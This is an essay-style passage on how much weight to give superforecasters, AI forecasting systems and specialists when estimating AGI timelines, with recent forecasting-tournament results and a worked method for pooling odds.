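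Benjamin Todd's review for 80,000 Hours gives several reasons not to rely heavily on the XPT's superforecasters. They answered before ChatGPT's release, they lacked expertise in AI, and their forecasts of growth in the computing power used for training had already proved wrong. They had also qualified as superforecasters by predicting near-term current events, a skill that might not carry over to forecasting a radically new technology decades away.

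The first reason doesn't apply to the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, LEAP, which made its AGI forecasts in 2026. The second is weaker than it was, because the panel's superforecasters and experts have mostly made similar forecasts. Wrong predictions are a fair reason to discount anyone's forecasts, and superforecasters aren't the only ones who have made them. As Todd notes, AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could by 2024 at the latest.

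Todd's last reason is the most important, and the best reply is that it applies to everyone. Company leaders have seen the newest systems but have no scored record of forecasting decades ahead. Publishing AI research is a different skill from predicting the whole field, as Todd says. If the long horizon should lower our trust in every group by a similar amount, superforecasters keep the same weight relative to the others.

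These forecasts deserve less weight relative to direct evidence about AI, though. Todd gives some weight to every group but relies mainly on his own analysis of what drives AI progress. Such an analysis can use facts that a panel's median doesn't show, and others can check its steps. But the analyst usually has no long-range record either, and one person's mistakes don't average out.

### AI forecasters have the same gap in their record

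AI systems now forecast short-run events about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that these systems had probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question. A year earlier, the professionals led by 20 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a lead of at least 1.25 points about a quarter of the time.

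People also compete directly with AI in the Metaculus Cup. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans took the first two places in one tournament and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. By November, Alexander thought that specialised systems equalled or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026).

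Good Judgment doubts that this means AI systems forecast as well as its own teams. It points out that the superforecasters in the institute's comparison worked largely alone, without the teamwork and updating that make them more accurate. It also suspects that some AI systems partly repackage prediction market prices.

These results don't measure accuracy on distant dates, because all 297 questions that Metaculus scored were about events between January and May 2026. A reader who doubts that superforecasters' skill carries over to AGI has the same reason to doubt AI models' forecasts. If superforecasters and AI models agree on a date, that is weak confirmation, because the models learn from human writing and may draw on the superforecasters' published forecasts.

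Forecasters seem to be particularly weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In one of his examples, from the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first. AGI forecasts depend on many of these questions, such as how fast progress would be if AI automated most AI research.

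The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation, to study the related problem of forecasting an action's effects. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Because a game covers thousands of years in a short time, the same approach could show how forecasting accuracy declines over long periods. However, the game's rules are fixed, whereas AGI might change how the real world works.

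### When to defer, and how far

Deferring doesn't have to be all or nothing. One way to defer partly is to take a weighted geometric mean of the odds, where *w* is the weight given to the panel:

pooled odds = (own odds)^(1 − *w*) × (panel's odds)^*w*

A reader might give AGI an 80% chance by 2047, while the answers from LEAP's superforecasters imply about 40%. If the reader averages the two forecasts in log odds, giving the panel half the weight lowers the reader's forecast to 62%, and giving it a quarter lowers it to 72%.

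The panel deserves more weight on questions that resemble the ones it has been scored on. Predicting whether China will blockade Taiwan within a year, or whether a government will pass a law restricting large training runs, is close to ordinary geopolitical forecasting. AI specialists with good forecasting records are better guides to technical questions, such as whether an AI that learned from problems with checkable answers can do work that lacks such answers. These specialists are easier to find than they were in 2022, because benchmark forecasting contests now score them too.

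A forecast of AGI can combine both. Suppose specialists give AGI by 2035 a 50% chance if no war or ban interrupts AI development and a 10% chance if one does, and superforecasters give such an interruption a 20% chance. The combined forecast is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Deferring to forecasters also makes more sense when they have studied the subject, exchanged arguments and made their forecasts recently. A forecast made before a major surprise in AI deserves less weight than one made after forecasters have had time to consider it.

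How far to defer also depends on who is deferring. Someone with no forecasting record and little knowledge of AI has good reason to move most of the way towards a pooled forecast from superforecasters and specialists. An AI lab employee may know something the panel doesn't, but may also own shares that make an early date attractive. Having beaten the panel on a good number of resolved AI questions is a much better reason to hold out against its forecast than merely finding its date too early or too late.
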